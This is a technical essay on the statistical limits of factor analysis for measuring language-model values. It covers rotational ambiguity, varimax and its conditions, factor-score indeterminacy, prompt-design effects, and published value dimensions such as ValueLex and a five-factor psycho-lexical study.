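The dimensions can be transformed even more freely if they may correlate, as values plausibly do, because any invertible matrix can then replace T. Fixing each dimension's variance at 1 still leaves m(m − 1) free quantities, or 20 for five dimensions. In *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, Cui and Xu (2026) support correlated dimensions by quoting the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who saw no more reason to require uncorrelated mental traits than to require uncorrelated height and weight. They also show that the problem persists when the data are yes-or-no answers and the model is logistic or probit,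 because the answers still depend on the positions only through the product Λf.

### Six behaviors and two descriptions

Suppose three of the six measured behaviors are admitting uncertainty, correcting a user's mistake and reporting one's own errors. Each loads 0.8 on a dimension we call honesty. The other three are declining dangerous requests, warning about risks and checking before an irreversible step, and each loads 0.8 on harm avoidance. With all scores standardized, two behaviors in the same group have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and behaviors from different groups are uncorrelated.

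Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new dimensions. One is the sum of honesty and harm avoidance divided by √2, which we might call general conscientiousness. The other is their difference divided by √2, or candor versus caution. Every loading is now 0.8/√2 = 0.566 in size:

| Behaviors | Honesty | Harm avoidance | General conscientiousness | Candor versus caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three honesty behaviors | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
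| Three harm-avoidance behaviors | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | −0.566 |

The new loadings give the same correlations, 0.566² + 0.566² = 0.64 within a group and 0.566² − 0.566² = 0 between groups.

The honesty behaviors are uncorrelated with the harm-avoidance behaviors in both halves of the table, so the data contain no sign of a trade-off between them. Still, a reader would probably draw different conclusions from the two halves. The left half suggests two unrelated values that a developer could train separately. The right half suggests one broad virtue, plus a scale on which a model gains candor by giving up caution, but this apparent trade-off comes from the choice of axes.

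If the dimensions are allowed to correlate, "honesty" and "general conscientiousness" would fit equally well. Their correlation would be 0.71, and the harm-avoidance behaviors would load 1.13 on conscientiousness and −0.8 on honesty. Honesty would then appear to reduce harm avoidance when conscientiousness is held fixed, even though the behaviors are the same.

### EM keeps the orientation it starts with

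For the judge in the first example, EM stopped at whichever point of the ridge its starting values led to. In factor analysis, we can work out exactly how the starting values affect the orientation. Given the current Λ and Ψ, the E-step computes each model's expected position,

E[f | x] = M⁻¹ΛᵀΨ⁻¹x, where M = I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ

and the M-step computes new loadings from sums over all the models in the data:

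Λ_new = (Σ x E[f | x]ᵀ)(Σ E[ffᵀ | x])⁻¹

Suppose a second run starts from ΛT instead of Λ, with the same Ψ. M becomes TᵀMT, so the expected positions become TᵀE[f | x]. In the M-step, the first sum is multiplied on the right by T, and the second sum becomes Tᵀ(Σ E[ffᵀ | x])T. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives Λ_new T. After every iteration, the second run is therefore still a rotated copy of the first and has the same likelihood.

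In the six-behavior example, a run that starts with loadings of 0.5 on honesty and harm avoidance, and zeros elsewhere, converges to the loadings in the left half of the table. Rotating these starting values by 45 degrees, to loadings of plus or minus 0.354, makes the run converge to those in the right half. Rotating them by 20 degrees gives each behavior a final loading of 0.75 on one axis and 0.27 on the other, ignoring signs. Random starting values would give an arbitrary angle. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, also say that EM reaches an arbitrary rotation in a closely related model.

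*Quotient EM under Misspecification* (Mallik, 2026) generalizes the argument to any latent variable model with a symmetry of this kind. Data can estimate only the whole family of equivalent settings, so it makes no sense to ask how fast EM approaches one particular member.

Adding a preference for some orientations doesn't always remove the dependence on starting values. *Bayesian group latent factor analysis with structured sparsity* (2014) describes a model whose prior favors loadings near zero, so some orientations score better than others. The paper warns that EM may still get stuck in a poor orientation, and adds a rotation step to the first few iterations to help EM escape.

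### What every rotation preserves

Factor analysis can still identify the properties that all rotations share. One is the subspace, the set of behavior patterns that the dimensions can produce together. In the example, it contains every pattern in which the honesty behaviors move together and so do the harm-avoidance behaviors. Another is the communality of each behavior, the share of its variance that the dimensions explain. Every behavior in the example has a communality of 0.64, calculated as 0.8² + 0² in one rotation and 0.566² + 0.566² in another.

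Every rotation also gives the same predictions. If a model scores one standard deviation above average on two of the honesty behaviors, every rotation predicts that it will score 0.78 standard deviations above average on the third and average on each harm-avoidance behavior. A study that uses the dimensions only to predict held-out behavior therefore doesn't need to fix the axes, but good predictions also aren't evidence for the names given to the axes.

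The strength of a dimension depends on the rotation. Suppose the harm-avoidance loadings were 0.6 instead of 0.8. Honesty would then account for 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 units of variance and harm avoidance for 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. After a 45-degree rotation, each new dimension would account for 1.50. A claim that honesty is the strongest value in a group of models therefore depends on an assumption about the axes.

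Measuring the same models repeatedly, for example after each round of training, does not by itself remove the ambiguity. If the models' positions change according to f(t + 1) = Af(t) + noise, then replacing f by Rf and A by RAR⁻¹, for any invertible R, gives an equivalent description with suitably changed loadings and noise. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) states this result for linear Gaussian models and adds that requiring A to be diagonal, so that no dimension influences another over time, does not help. This second claim seems too strong. Suppose honesty keeps 90% of its deviation from average at each step and harm avoidance keeps 50%. On axes turned by 45 degrees, each dimension would keep 70% of its own deviation and receive 20% of the other's. Requiring a diagonal A would therefore exclude those axes, unless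 both values persisted at the same rate.

### Fixing loadings at zero

The most direct way to choose an orientation is to assume in advance that certain behaviors do not depend on certain values, which fixes those loadings at zero. Cui and Xu prove that this takes at least m(m − 1)/2 zeros for m uncorrelated dimensions, the number of free angles, and at least m(m − 1) for correlated ones. With two uncorrelated dimensions, one zero is enough. If admitting uncertainty has no loading on the second dimension, the only orientation left is the one whose dimensions are honesty and harm avoidance, apart from changes of sign.

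The zeros also have to be in the right places. With three uncorrelated dimensions, suppose one behavior has a zero on the first dimension and another has zeros on the second and third. That makes the required three zeros, but the second and third dimensions have the same pattern of zeros, so they can still rotate into each other. Cui and Xu give a numerical case with exactly two solutions, in which three behaviors each have a zero on a different dimension. When dimensions may correlate, each one needs at least m − 1 behaviors that it does not affect. A common way to achieve this is to find one "pure" behavior for each value, which depends on that value alone.

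However, data cannot test the minimum set of zeros, because some rotation of the fitted loadings will always satisfy it. If the real dimensions were general conscientiousness and candor-versus-caution, a zero loading for admitting uncertainty would be wrong, but the model would still fit perfectly. Additional zeros can be tested. The left half of the table has six zeros, five more than necessary, and a poor fit would have shown that no orientation has all six. But a good fit shows only that such an orientation exists. A researcher who required equal loadings on one dimension and equal but opposite loadings on the other would also get a perfect fit.

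### Simple structure and varimax

Researchers who don't know which loadings should be zero can look for the orientation with the most zeros. Thurstone proposed this in the 1930s and called the goal simple structure. Rohe and Zeng reprint the five rules he gave in 1947. In rough paraphrase, every behavior should have a zero loading on at least one dimension, and every dimension should have several zero loadings. For any two dimensions, several behaviors should load on one and not the other, and only a few should load on both. If there are four or more dimensions in total, a large share of the behaviors should load on neither of the two.

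Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the result by eye. In a plot of the loadings on two dimensions, he wanted most points at the origin or in two streaks along the axes. If the points were spread evenly inside a circle, he wrote, the plot "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 turned this into a calculation. For each dimension, it takes the variance of the squared loadings, which is high when some loadings are large and the rest are near zero, and it looks for the rotation with the highest total:

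V = Σ over dimensions of [mean of λ⁴ − (mean of λ²)²]

On the honesty axis, the squared loadings are 0.64 for three behaviors and 0 for three, so their variance is 0.1024. The total for both axes is 0.2048. When we turn the axes by an angle θ, the total becomes 0.2048 × cos²(2θ), which is 0.12 at 20 degrees and zero at 45. Varimax maximizes this total, so it selects the honesty and harm avoidance axes.

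Varimax would give the same result whatever had produced these data. Suppose training had given models a general conscientiousness and a separate tendency towards candor or caution, with the loadings in the right half of the table. The correlations would be the same, so varimax would still report honesty and harm avoidance. Used on its own, simple structure is therefore a preference among descriptions. The choice of criterion is also open. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) points out that no single criterion captures every aspect of simple structure, and that the usual optimization methods depend strongly on their starting values.

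### Independent values with heavy tails

Rohe and Zeng argue that rotation is more than a matter of convenience. They use James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian stays the same when rotated in any direction. If the latent dimensions are independent and not Gaussian, rotating them detectably changes the distribution of the data, even though the covariances stay the same.

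The trace appears in the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable in standard units. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and is higher for a variable with heavier tails. Suppose all the dimensions are independent and have kurtosis κ. Mix them with weights aⱼ whose squares add up to 1. The kurtosis of the mixture is

3 + (κ − 3) · Σ aⱼ⁴

The sum of fourth powers is 1 if a single weight is plus or minus 1, and smaller for any mixture of two or more dimensions. Suppose eight models in nine are exactly average in honesty and the ninth is far above or below, and that harm avoidance independently has the same distribution. Both dimensions then have a kurtosis of 9. General conscientiousness and candor-versus-caution, which each mix the two equally, have a kurtosis of 3 + 6 × 1/2 = 6. In a plot, most of the exceptional models would lie along two lines, one for honesty and one for harm avoidance,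 and these lines would be visible however we drew the axes. For Gaussian dimensions, κ − 3 is zero, so every mixture has a kurtosis of 3.

Varimax chooses the rotation with the largest fourth powers, so it finds the original dimensions when they have heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that it recovers them up to order and sign if the dimensions are independent, each has a kurtosis above 3, and the models are independent draws from one population. Their proof applies varimax to the models' positions, but they show that it also works for loadings that meet the same conditions across behaviors. They also prove that any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, though not always, has a kurtosis above 3. They think researchers who followed Thurstone's advice and checked for many zeros were unknowingly checking the condition that makes the rotation identifiable.

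Their illustration uses the words in 300,000 New York Times articles. Pairwise plots of the principal components show streaks at various angles, and varimax lines the streaks up with the axes. This is good evidence that some real data have a preferred orientation. But an analysis that assumes Gaussian dimensions cannot detect this orientation, because a Gaussian likelihood depends on the data only through means and covariances.

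Independence is the most doubtful of these conditions for the values of language models. Developers often train for honesty and harm avoidance together, so models with more of one may well have more of the other. Models that share a base model or a training set are not independent draws either.

The shape of the distribution also matters. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), which covers the separation of independent sources in general, explains that at most one source may be Gaussian, since two Gaussian sources can rotate into each other. If the observations contain Gaussian noise, the sources may also remain uncertain by an additional Gaussian term. Varimax picks the wrong axes if the sources have lighter tails than a Gaussian. Values spread evenly over a range have a kurtosis of 1.8, while an equal mixture of two of them has 3 − 1.2 × 1/2 = 2.4. Varimax would select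 the mixture because its kurtosis is higher, and would report general conscientiousness and candor versus caution even if the independent sources were honesty and harm avoidance.

The method may also need many models. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that varimax fails unless the sample grows at least as fast as the square of the number of dimensions. The sample size they show to be sufficient also rises as the kurtosis approaches 3, growing by a factor of between roughly ten and a hundred if the excess over 3 shrinks tenfold. A study of a few dozen language models might have too little data even if all the other conditions hold.

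Finally, the proof applies to the best possible varimax rotation, which software may not find. Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, note that the criterion has spurious solutions and that, to their knowledge, no existing algorithm was guaranteed to avoid them. They propose finding the axes one at a time and prove that this recovers the loadings, again assuming the dimensions are independent and heavy-tailed.

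### Why principal components are unique

Principal component analysis (PCA) seems to avoid the problem. Its first component is the direction in which the behaviors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. These directions are unique, apart from their signs, unless two components have equal variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to the benchmark scores of language models, notes that PCA picks out specific directions because they maximize variance, while factor analysis determines only the subspace.

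The uniqueness comes from the rule and says nothing about how the data arose. Tipping and Bishop show this by treating PCA as a latent variable model. The likelihood has its maximum at

Λ = U(L − σ²I)^{1/2}R

where U holds the leading principal directions, L their variances and σ² the noise variance. R is any rotation, and choosing R = I for simplicity gives the usual components. In the same spirit, Rohe and Zeng show that in their model, before measurement noise, the principal components are the true dimensions after rescaling and an unknown rotation, which is why they apply varimax afterwards.

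A small change to the six-behavior example shows how the components can mislead. Suppose honesty and harm avoidance are the real dimensions but have a correlation of 0.1. Behaviors from different groups then have a correlation of 0.064. The first principal component, general conscientiousness, weights all six behaviors equally and has a variance of 2.47. The second, candor versus caution, contrasts the two groups and has a variance of 2.09. Because these variances differ, PCA returns the two components as its unique answer, although by assumption neither is a real dimension. If the correlation were exactly zero, both variances would be 2.28 and PCA would have no unique answer.

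The components also depend on which behaviors the researcher chose to measure. If we test the same language models on three more honesty behaviors of the same kind, the first component's loadings change from 0.64 on every behavior to 0.83 on the honesty behaviors and 0.16 on the others. A researcher would now probably call this component honesty.

Maximum likelihood factor analysis often uses a similar convention, requiring ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ to be diagonal. Münch (2021), in *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*, notes that this restriction has no apparent interpretation and that researchers therefore often rotate the loadings afterwards. In the original six-behavior example, the convention doesn't select an orientation, because the matrix is diagonal at every angle. Such conventions do no harm if later steps treat all rotations alike. But *Rotation Invariant Householder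 Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) warns that further analysis may be sensitive to the arbitrary choice, as it would be if someone interpreted each axis separately.

### Nonlinear models

Independence and heavy tails identify the dimensions only because the model is linear. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove that neural networks cannot recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position, without further assumptions. For any two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix all of them while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. If the network that turns latent variables into observations can take any form, it can undo the mixing, so the original and mixed variables can produce the same distribution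 of observations.

One such map converts each variable to its percentile, converts the percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, rotates the Gaussian values, and then reverses the first two steps. Suppose a language model is at the 90th percentile of honesty and the 50th of harm avoidance. Its Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, so the model is at the 82nd percentile on both new dimensions. This works for any continuous distribution, so heavy tails no longer help. The conversion to Gaussian values removes them before the rotation, and the reverse conversion restores them afterwards.

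The theorem covers models that can take any form, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. They therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team also found no reliable way to identify the successful models without using the true factors. Researchers who study values don't know the true factors, so they could not tell which runs had succeeded.

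More recent work studies models that are less restrictive than the linear model but not completely unrestricted. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) consider yes-or-no behaviors. The probability of each "yes" is a known function, such as the logistic, of a weighted sum of the latent positions, whose distribution is unknown. They prove that exact identifiability fails for almost all parameter values, because a suitable change in the distribution can offset any small enough change in the weights (the loadings). Under mild conditions, however, the ambiguity is at most C · exp(−c(log p)²) for p behaviors and some constants C and c. This bound shrinks faster than any inverse power of p, so with many behaviors, not knowing the distribution adds little ambiguity.

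This measure of ambiguity deliberately excludes rotation, and adding more behaviors does not reduce the rotational ambiguity at all. Cui and Xu also find that the number of dimensions can be uncertain. A model with an additional, weak dimension can give the same distribution of answers as a model without it, provided the positions on the remaining dimensions are distributed slightly differently. Such data might therefore not show whether a weak fifth value exists.

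*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of finding the correct rotation. It starts from a learned representation that is already correct up to rotation and has Gaussian latent variables, whose distribution cannot reveal the axes. It therefore uses each variable's "dependency footprint", the set of observations that the variable affects. If no two footprints are identical and the effects of different variables do not cancel, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the true variables up to order and sign. This method is close to Thurstone's simple structure, but it has a proof and stated conditions.

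In the six-behavior example, the conditions hold if honesty and harm avoidance are the real dimensions, because each affects a different set of three behaviors. They fail if the real dimensions are general conscientiousness and candor versus caution, because both affect all six. In a linear model, the condition on cancellation also fails whenever a behavior depends on two values, because the effects are constants, such as 0.566 and 0.566, and some rotation can always cancel one against the other. To apply the theorem to behaviors that depend on several values, researchers would need reason to believe that each value's effect varies with a model's position, and that it varies differently for different values.

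## Scores that stay undetermined after the dimensions are fixed

Even if researchers have found the right axes and know every loading exactly, they still can't determine how honest each language model is. Psychometricians call a position on a dimension a factor score, and the ambiguity that remains in these scores factor indeterminacy. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, places it third in a hierarchy of problems, after uncertainty about the unexplained variances (Ψ) and rotation. Testing more language models would not remove the indeterminacy, because it is not a sampling problem.

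### More unknowns than equations

Take honesty alone, with the same three honesty behaviors as before, but with loadings of 0.6. For any one language model,

x₁ = 0.6f + ε₁
x₂ = 0.6f + ε₂
x₃ = 0.6f + ε₃

Here f is the honesty score, and each ε is a unique factor containing whatever is specific to one behavior, including measurement noise. We have to infer four numbers, f and the three ε's, from three observed ones. In general, we have to infer m common factors and p unique factors from p behaviors, as Peeters (2026) explains in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. Adding a behavior never eliminates the m extra unknowns, because each new behavior adds its own unique factor.

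For a single language model, any value of f would satisfy the equations, since the ε's can make up the difference. The factor model narrows the choice by assuming that, across the whole population of language models, f has variance 1, each ε has variance 0.64, and all four are uncorrelated. These assumptions exclude most ways of assigning scores, but infinitely many remain.

### What is wrong with the best estimate

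The usual estimate of f is its expected value given the behaviors, which EM also computes in its E-step. In this example it is

f̂ = 0.349(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

No other linear combination of the behaviors has a higher correlation with f. The square of that correlation, R², is the share of the factor's variance that the behaviors can predict. For p behaviors with the same loading λ and uncorrelated unique factors,

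R² = pλ² / (pλ² + 1 − λ²)

which is 1.08/1.72 = 0.63 for the three behaviors. Peeters describes three faces of indeterminacy, all of which appear whenever R² is below 1.

Honesty scores are uncertain because the behaviors leave 37% of the variance in honesty unpredicted. The typical error in a score is √0.37 = 0.61, on a scale where the standard deviation across language models is 1.

The estimates also do not have the distribution that the factor model postulates. Their variance is 0.63 instead of 1, so language models appear to differ less in honesty than they do under the factor model. The estimated unique factors, x − 0.6f̂, have correlations of −0.26 with each other and 0.40 with f̂, where the factor model requires zero. Rescaling the estimates to variance 1 doesn't fix this, because their correlation with each behavior stays at 0.76 instead of the required 0.6.

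The last is non-uniqueness. We can construct scores that do meet every requirement by adding an arbitrary part to the estimate:

f′ = f̂ + 0.61s

Here s is any standard Gaussian variable independent of the three behaviors. It could be a random number we draw for each language model, or a trait that nobody measured. The variance of f′ is 0.63 + 0.37 = 1, its correlation with each behavior is 0.6, and the corresponding unique factors are uncorrelated. The same holds for f″ = f̂ − 0.61s, and for every other choice of s.

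### Guttman's bound

In 1955, the psychometrician Louis Guttman measured the problem by the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of a factor. Every valid version has the same covariances with the behaviors, so its best prediction from them is always f̂. What remains is uncorrelated with f̂ and has variance 1 − R². The correlation between two versions is therefore R² plus the covariance of their remainders. This covariance is lowest when one remainder is the negative of the other, as in f′ and f″, and it then equals −(1 − R²). So the minimum is

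R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

For three behaviors with loadings of 0.6, that is 0.26. The last column of the table shows how often two versions at this minimum would put a random pair of language models in opposite orders, if all the variables are Gaussian:

| Behaviors with loading 0.6 | R² | Minimum correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 28% |
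| 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 3% |

For example, suppose language model A is one standard deviation above average on all three behaviors and language model B is half a standard deviation above. Their estimated honesty scores are 1.05 and 0.52. If s is −1 for A and +1 for B, f′ gives A 0.44 and B 1.13, so B scores as more honest. f″ gives A 1.66 and B −0.09, so A does. Both versions reproduce the observed behavior exactly. With 30 behaviors and the same average results, the estimates would be 1.57 and 0.79, and the arbitrary part would shrink to 0.24s. With these values of s, A would score higher on both versions, and the order could reverse only if the two models' values of s differed by more than 3.3.

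*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) proposes that estimated scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and considers 80% or 90% more reasonable. The 50% minimum (R² = 0.5) is very permissive, because two valid sets of honesty scores can still be uncorrelated at that level.

When all the loadings are equal, R² is also the reliability of the total score, which many test developers already report. A reliability of 0.8 therefore allows two versions to have a correlation as low as 0.6. Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* makes the same connection for repeated measurements, where the minimum correlation is a lower-bound estimate of reliability.

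### One uncertain score or many valid ones

The dispute over what this means is almost as old as factor analysis. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a general intelligence, g. Edwin Wilson pointed out in a review that more than one variable could serve as g. In the 1930s, as Peeters recounts, Piaggio split g into a part determined by the tests and an undetermined part, and showed that the undetermined part vanishes as the number of tests approaches infinity. Guttman later extended these results to several correlated factors. When the argument resumed in the 1970s, Steiger (1979) noted in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's* that psychometricians had already discussed the same issue widely around 1930.

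In the 1980s, David Bartholomew argued that the puzzle came from treating the score as an unknown constant when it is a random variable. Indeterminacy then means only that the score's posterior distribution has some width. For language model A, the posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a 95% interval from −0.15 to 2.24. The probability that A is more honest than B is 73% with three behaviors and 99% with thirty. On this view, a ranking needs only error bars. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) follows this practice. It scores 5,055 language models on 858 benchmark questions and gives intervals for their ranks on each factor, including one named "misconception resistance".

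In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald (1974) had already objected to Guttman's measure on related grounds. McDonald treats a factor as unobservable but uniquely defined, even though its numerical values are indeterminate. On this view, f′ and f″ can't both be the true honesty score, so the correlation that measures our error is the one between the estimate and the true score, which is √0.63 = 0.79, rather than the one between f′ and f″.

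Michael Maraun rejected this view in 1996. He argued that satisfying the equations of the factor model is the only criterion for being the common factor, and f′ and f″ both satisfy them. Speaking of one true score with uncertainty around it requires an idea of honesty from outside the model. A posterior distribution describes uncertainty about a variable, and Maraun argued that nobody has yet specified which variable.

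This matters when someone uses the scores to predict other behavior. Suppose s is a language model's tendency to report truthfully on long tasks that nobody checks, and is independent of the three measured behaviors. Then s has a correlation of 0.61 with f′ and −0.61 with f″. Both are valid versions of honesty, so whether more honest models report more truthfully on unchecked tasks depends on which version is used.

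Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should quantify the uncertainty, but concludes that this does not resolve the problem. The estimates still violate the assumptions of the factor model, and very different sets of scores can all have high posterior plausibility. Peeters sees only one remedy, which is to observe so many behaviors that all the valid sets of scores converge.

If honesty means only what the three behaviors have in common, Bartholomew's intervals seem to be enough for comparing A and B. Conclusions about unchecked tasks also depend on what else we take honesty to include.

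### Thousands of prompts

Measuring more behaviors is a serious reply to the problem of undetermined scores, since a language model can answer thousands of questions about its honesty, which few people would do. Peeters supports this reply with a theorem. As the number of behaviors grows without limit, the uncertainty vanishes, the estimates take on the postulated distribution, and all the valid versions of the scores become the same. Peeters therefore suggests that the factor model may suit data with thousands of variables better than the short surveys psychologists usually apply it to.

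The theorem requires that each factor keep a fixed share of the behaviors as the total grows, and that the information each of these behaviors adds not shrink towards zero. With independent errors, a behavior with loading λ contributes λ²/(1 − λ²), and R² = I/(1 + I), where I is the sum of these contributions. Suppose the first prompt has a loading of 0.6 and so contributes 0.5625, the second contributes a quarter as much, the third a ninth, and so on, because the researchers used their best prompts first. Even with infinitely many prompts, I would then reach only about 0.93 and R² about 0.48.

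Even when there are many prompts in total, there can be few per value. Thirty prompts that each measure just one of ten uncorrelated values give only three prompts per value, so the minimum correlation is again 0.26. Such "pure" behaviors help to fix the axes, but they leave little evidence about each value's score. Peeters similarly notes that methods that force many loadings to zero reduce determinacy, whereas rotating towards simple structure does not.

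Scores for broad values may stay undetermined however many prompts are used. Suppose a general factor called "alignment" influences honesty, harm avoidance and fairness, each with a loading of 0.6. Thousands of prompts could determine those three scores almost perfectly, but the general factor would still have only three indicators and an R² of 0.63. Peeters expects high indeterminacy in such higher-order factors for this reason, and argues that the problem accumulates in deep generative networks with several layers of latent variables.

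Repeating the same prompts also helps less than adding new ones. Suppose that, of each behavior's unexplained variance of 0.64, 0.24 comes from randomness in the answers and 0.40 from quirks of the prompt. Even unlimited repetition removes only the 0.24. With three prompts, this raises R² from 0.63 to 0.73 and the minimum correlation from 0.26 to 0.46.

### When the prompts share more than honesty

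The errors must also be independent, or at least not shared across the whole set of prompts. Suppose every prompt loads 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on an unrelated habit, such as a preference for cautious wording. All the correlations between prompts are then 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and a single factor with loadings of 0.72 fits them perfectly. With 1,000 prompts, a researcher would calculate an R² of 0.999 and a minimum correlation of 0.998. But this nearly determinate factor mixes honesty with cautious wording, and its correlation with honesty is 0.83. More prompts of the same kind would not raise that correlation. Even a researcher who knew about the habit could not get an R² above 0.69 for honesty, so two valid versions of the honesty scores could still have a correlation of only 0.38.

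Language models have habits that affect many answers at once. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 language models 500 multiple-choice knowledge questions. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern in their right and wrong answers was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to other letters, the pattern followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of the pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. An honesty test whose honest option was usually A would partly measure the same preference.

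The way researchers run a test can also create shared errors. In repeated runs of a single model, Ali detected no shared structure when each answer had its own random seed, but did when all the questions in a run used the same seed or the same worked examples. Using separate seeds and rotating the answer options are simple precautions. When Ali counted only questions that a model answered correctly in every rotation, little structure remained beyond overall skill.

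*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. After fitting a latent ability, it finds that the remaining correlations between benchmark questions average 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only about 1% of the HellaSwag pairs exceed the usual threshold for concern, probably because of shared templates or topics. However, these are ability tests, and the check would miss the cautious-wording habit, because a habit that affects every prompt equally becomes part of the fitted factor and leaves no correlation behind. Model size could have the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that latent factors can easily capture proxies for scale when researchers mean to measure a capability.

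### Which thousand prompts

Different collections of prompts can determine different factors, even if each collection satisfies all the conditions. Mulaik and McDonald (1978) prove in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* that although an infinite series of added variables determines a unique factor for that series, another series can determine a different factor for the same original variables.

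For example, two teams could each add prompts to the earlier study, which had two possible versions of honesty, f′ and f″. One team adds prompts about factual claims, which load 0.6 on f′. The other adds prompts about a language model's reports on its own work, which load 0.6 on f″. In each team's data, every pair of behaviors, including the original three, has a correlation of 0.36, so a single factor fits perfectly. As each team adds prompts, its honesty scores become more determinate, but the correlation between the two teams' scores approaches 0.26. Neither team can discover this from its own data. If they pooled their prompts, they would find correlations of only 0.09 between the two kinds of added prompts, and a single factor would no longer fit.

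McDonald (2003) answers in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* that an infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely, and that psychometrics needs such domains as its foundation. For honesty, this would mean deciding which situations count before estimating any scores. Steiger considers the appeal to infinite domains circular, because its defenders assume that unobserved variables will share the factor they have found. The objection is strongest when researchers keep only the prompts that fit their factor, since each team in the example could confirm its own version this way. They can avoid this by defining honesty in advance, choosing prompts whose content matches the definition, and keeping those that fit the factor badly. Peeters likewise recommends sampling from a set of variables with an idea of what they should measure, and warns that naming a factor neither explains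 it nor establishes that it exists.

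## Value and trait dimensions reported for language models

Researchers have extracted dimensions from real language-model output, unlike the invented examples of honesty and harm avoidance used so far. Their results include sets of three values, five values and six behavioral traits, as well as a single belief. Each result depends partly on how the models behave and partly on what the researchers measured, how many dimensions they kept and how they oriented the axes.

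### Three values from lists of words

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 language models to list their own values, with prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are". They varied sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and counted each combination of model and settings as a separate respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct value terms.

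The team used factor analysis to group terms that tended to occur together, regrouped them by meaning with an embedding model, and had GPT-4 name the groups. This method, ValueLex, gave three dimensions called Competence, Character and Integrity, with six subdimensions. The team chose the number of dimensions from the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each dimension accounts for. They didn't mention a rotation when describing the method. Regrouping by meaning would have altered any rotated solution anyway, so the three dimensions depend on the embedding model as well as on what the language models wrote.

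### Five values from 693 prompted subjects

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, inferred values from advice that models gave instead of asking models to name them. They collected 1,183 distinct value terms from model-written text and cut them to 123 by removing near-duplicates. They then put 123 advice-seeking questions, one per value, to 33 models under 21 different system prompts, which made 693 "subjects". Another model scored each subject's answers on every value, and PCA of the scores gave five factors:

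- Social Responsibility, with high loadings for equity, empathy and teamwork
- Risk-Taking, with challenge, boldness and adventure
- Rule-Following, with realism, order and responsibility
- Self-Competence, with confidence, impact and proactivity
- Rationality, with objectivity, reliance on evidence and logic

Honesty is one of the weaker members of Social Responsibility, with a loading of 0.50.

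The five factors group values differently from ValueLex's three, rather than subdividing them. ValueLex puts accuracy, efficiency and reliability together under Competence, while Ye and colleagues put accuracy under Social Responsibility and the other two under Rule-Following. A rotation could produce this regrouping, but the two teams also used different data. Biedma and colleagues recorded which words appear in the same list, and Ye and colleagues recorded which scores rise and fall together across subjects. These measures can give different results. For example, a model that lists "accuracy" may leave out "precision" as redundant, so two closely related values would rarely appear together.

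Ye and colleagues make a similar objection and test it using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The theory arranges ten values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The co-occurrences in ValueLex's data mostly contradict this arrangement. But this is weak evidence against ValueLex, because models might not share the human arrangement.

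Ye and colleagues don't say whether they rotated their components. They report that Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality correlate positively with each other and negatively with Risk-Taking. Standardized component scores are uncorrelated, even after a rotation that keeps the axes at right angles. They must therefore have let the axes correlate or computed the factor scores in another way, for example by averaging the values assigned to each factor. The published table gives each value's loading on its own factor only, so readers can't work out the loadings under other rotations.

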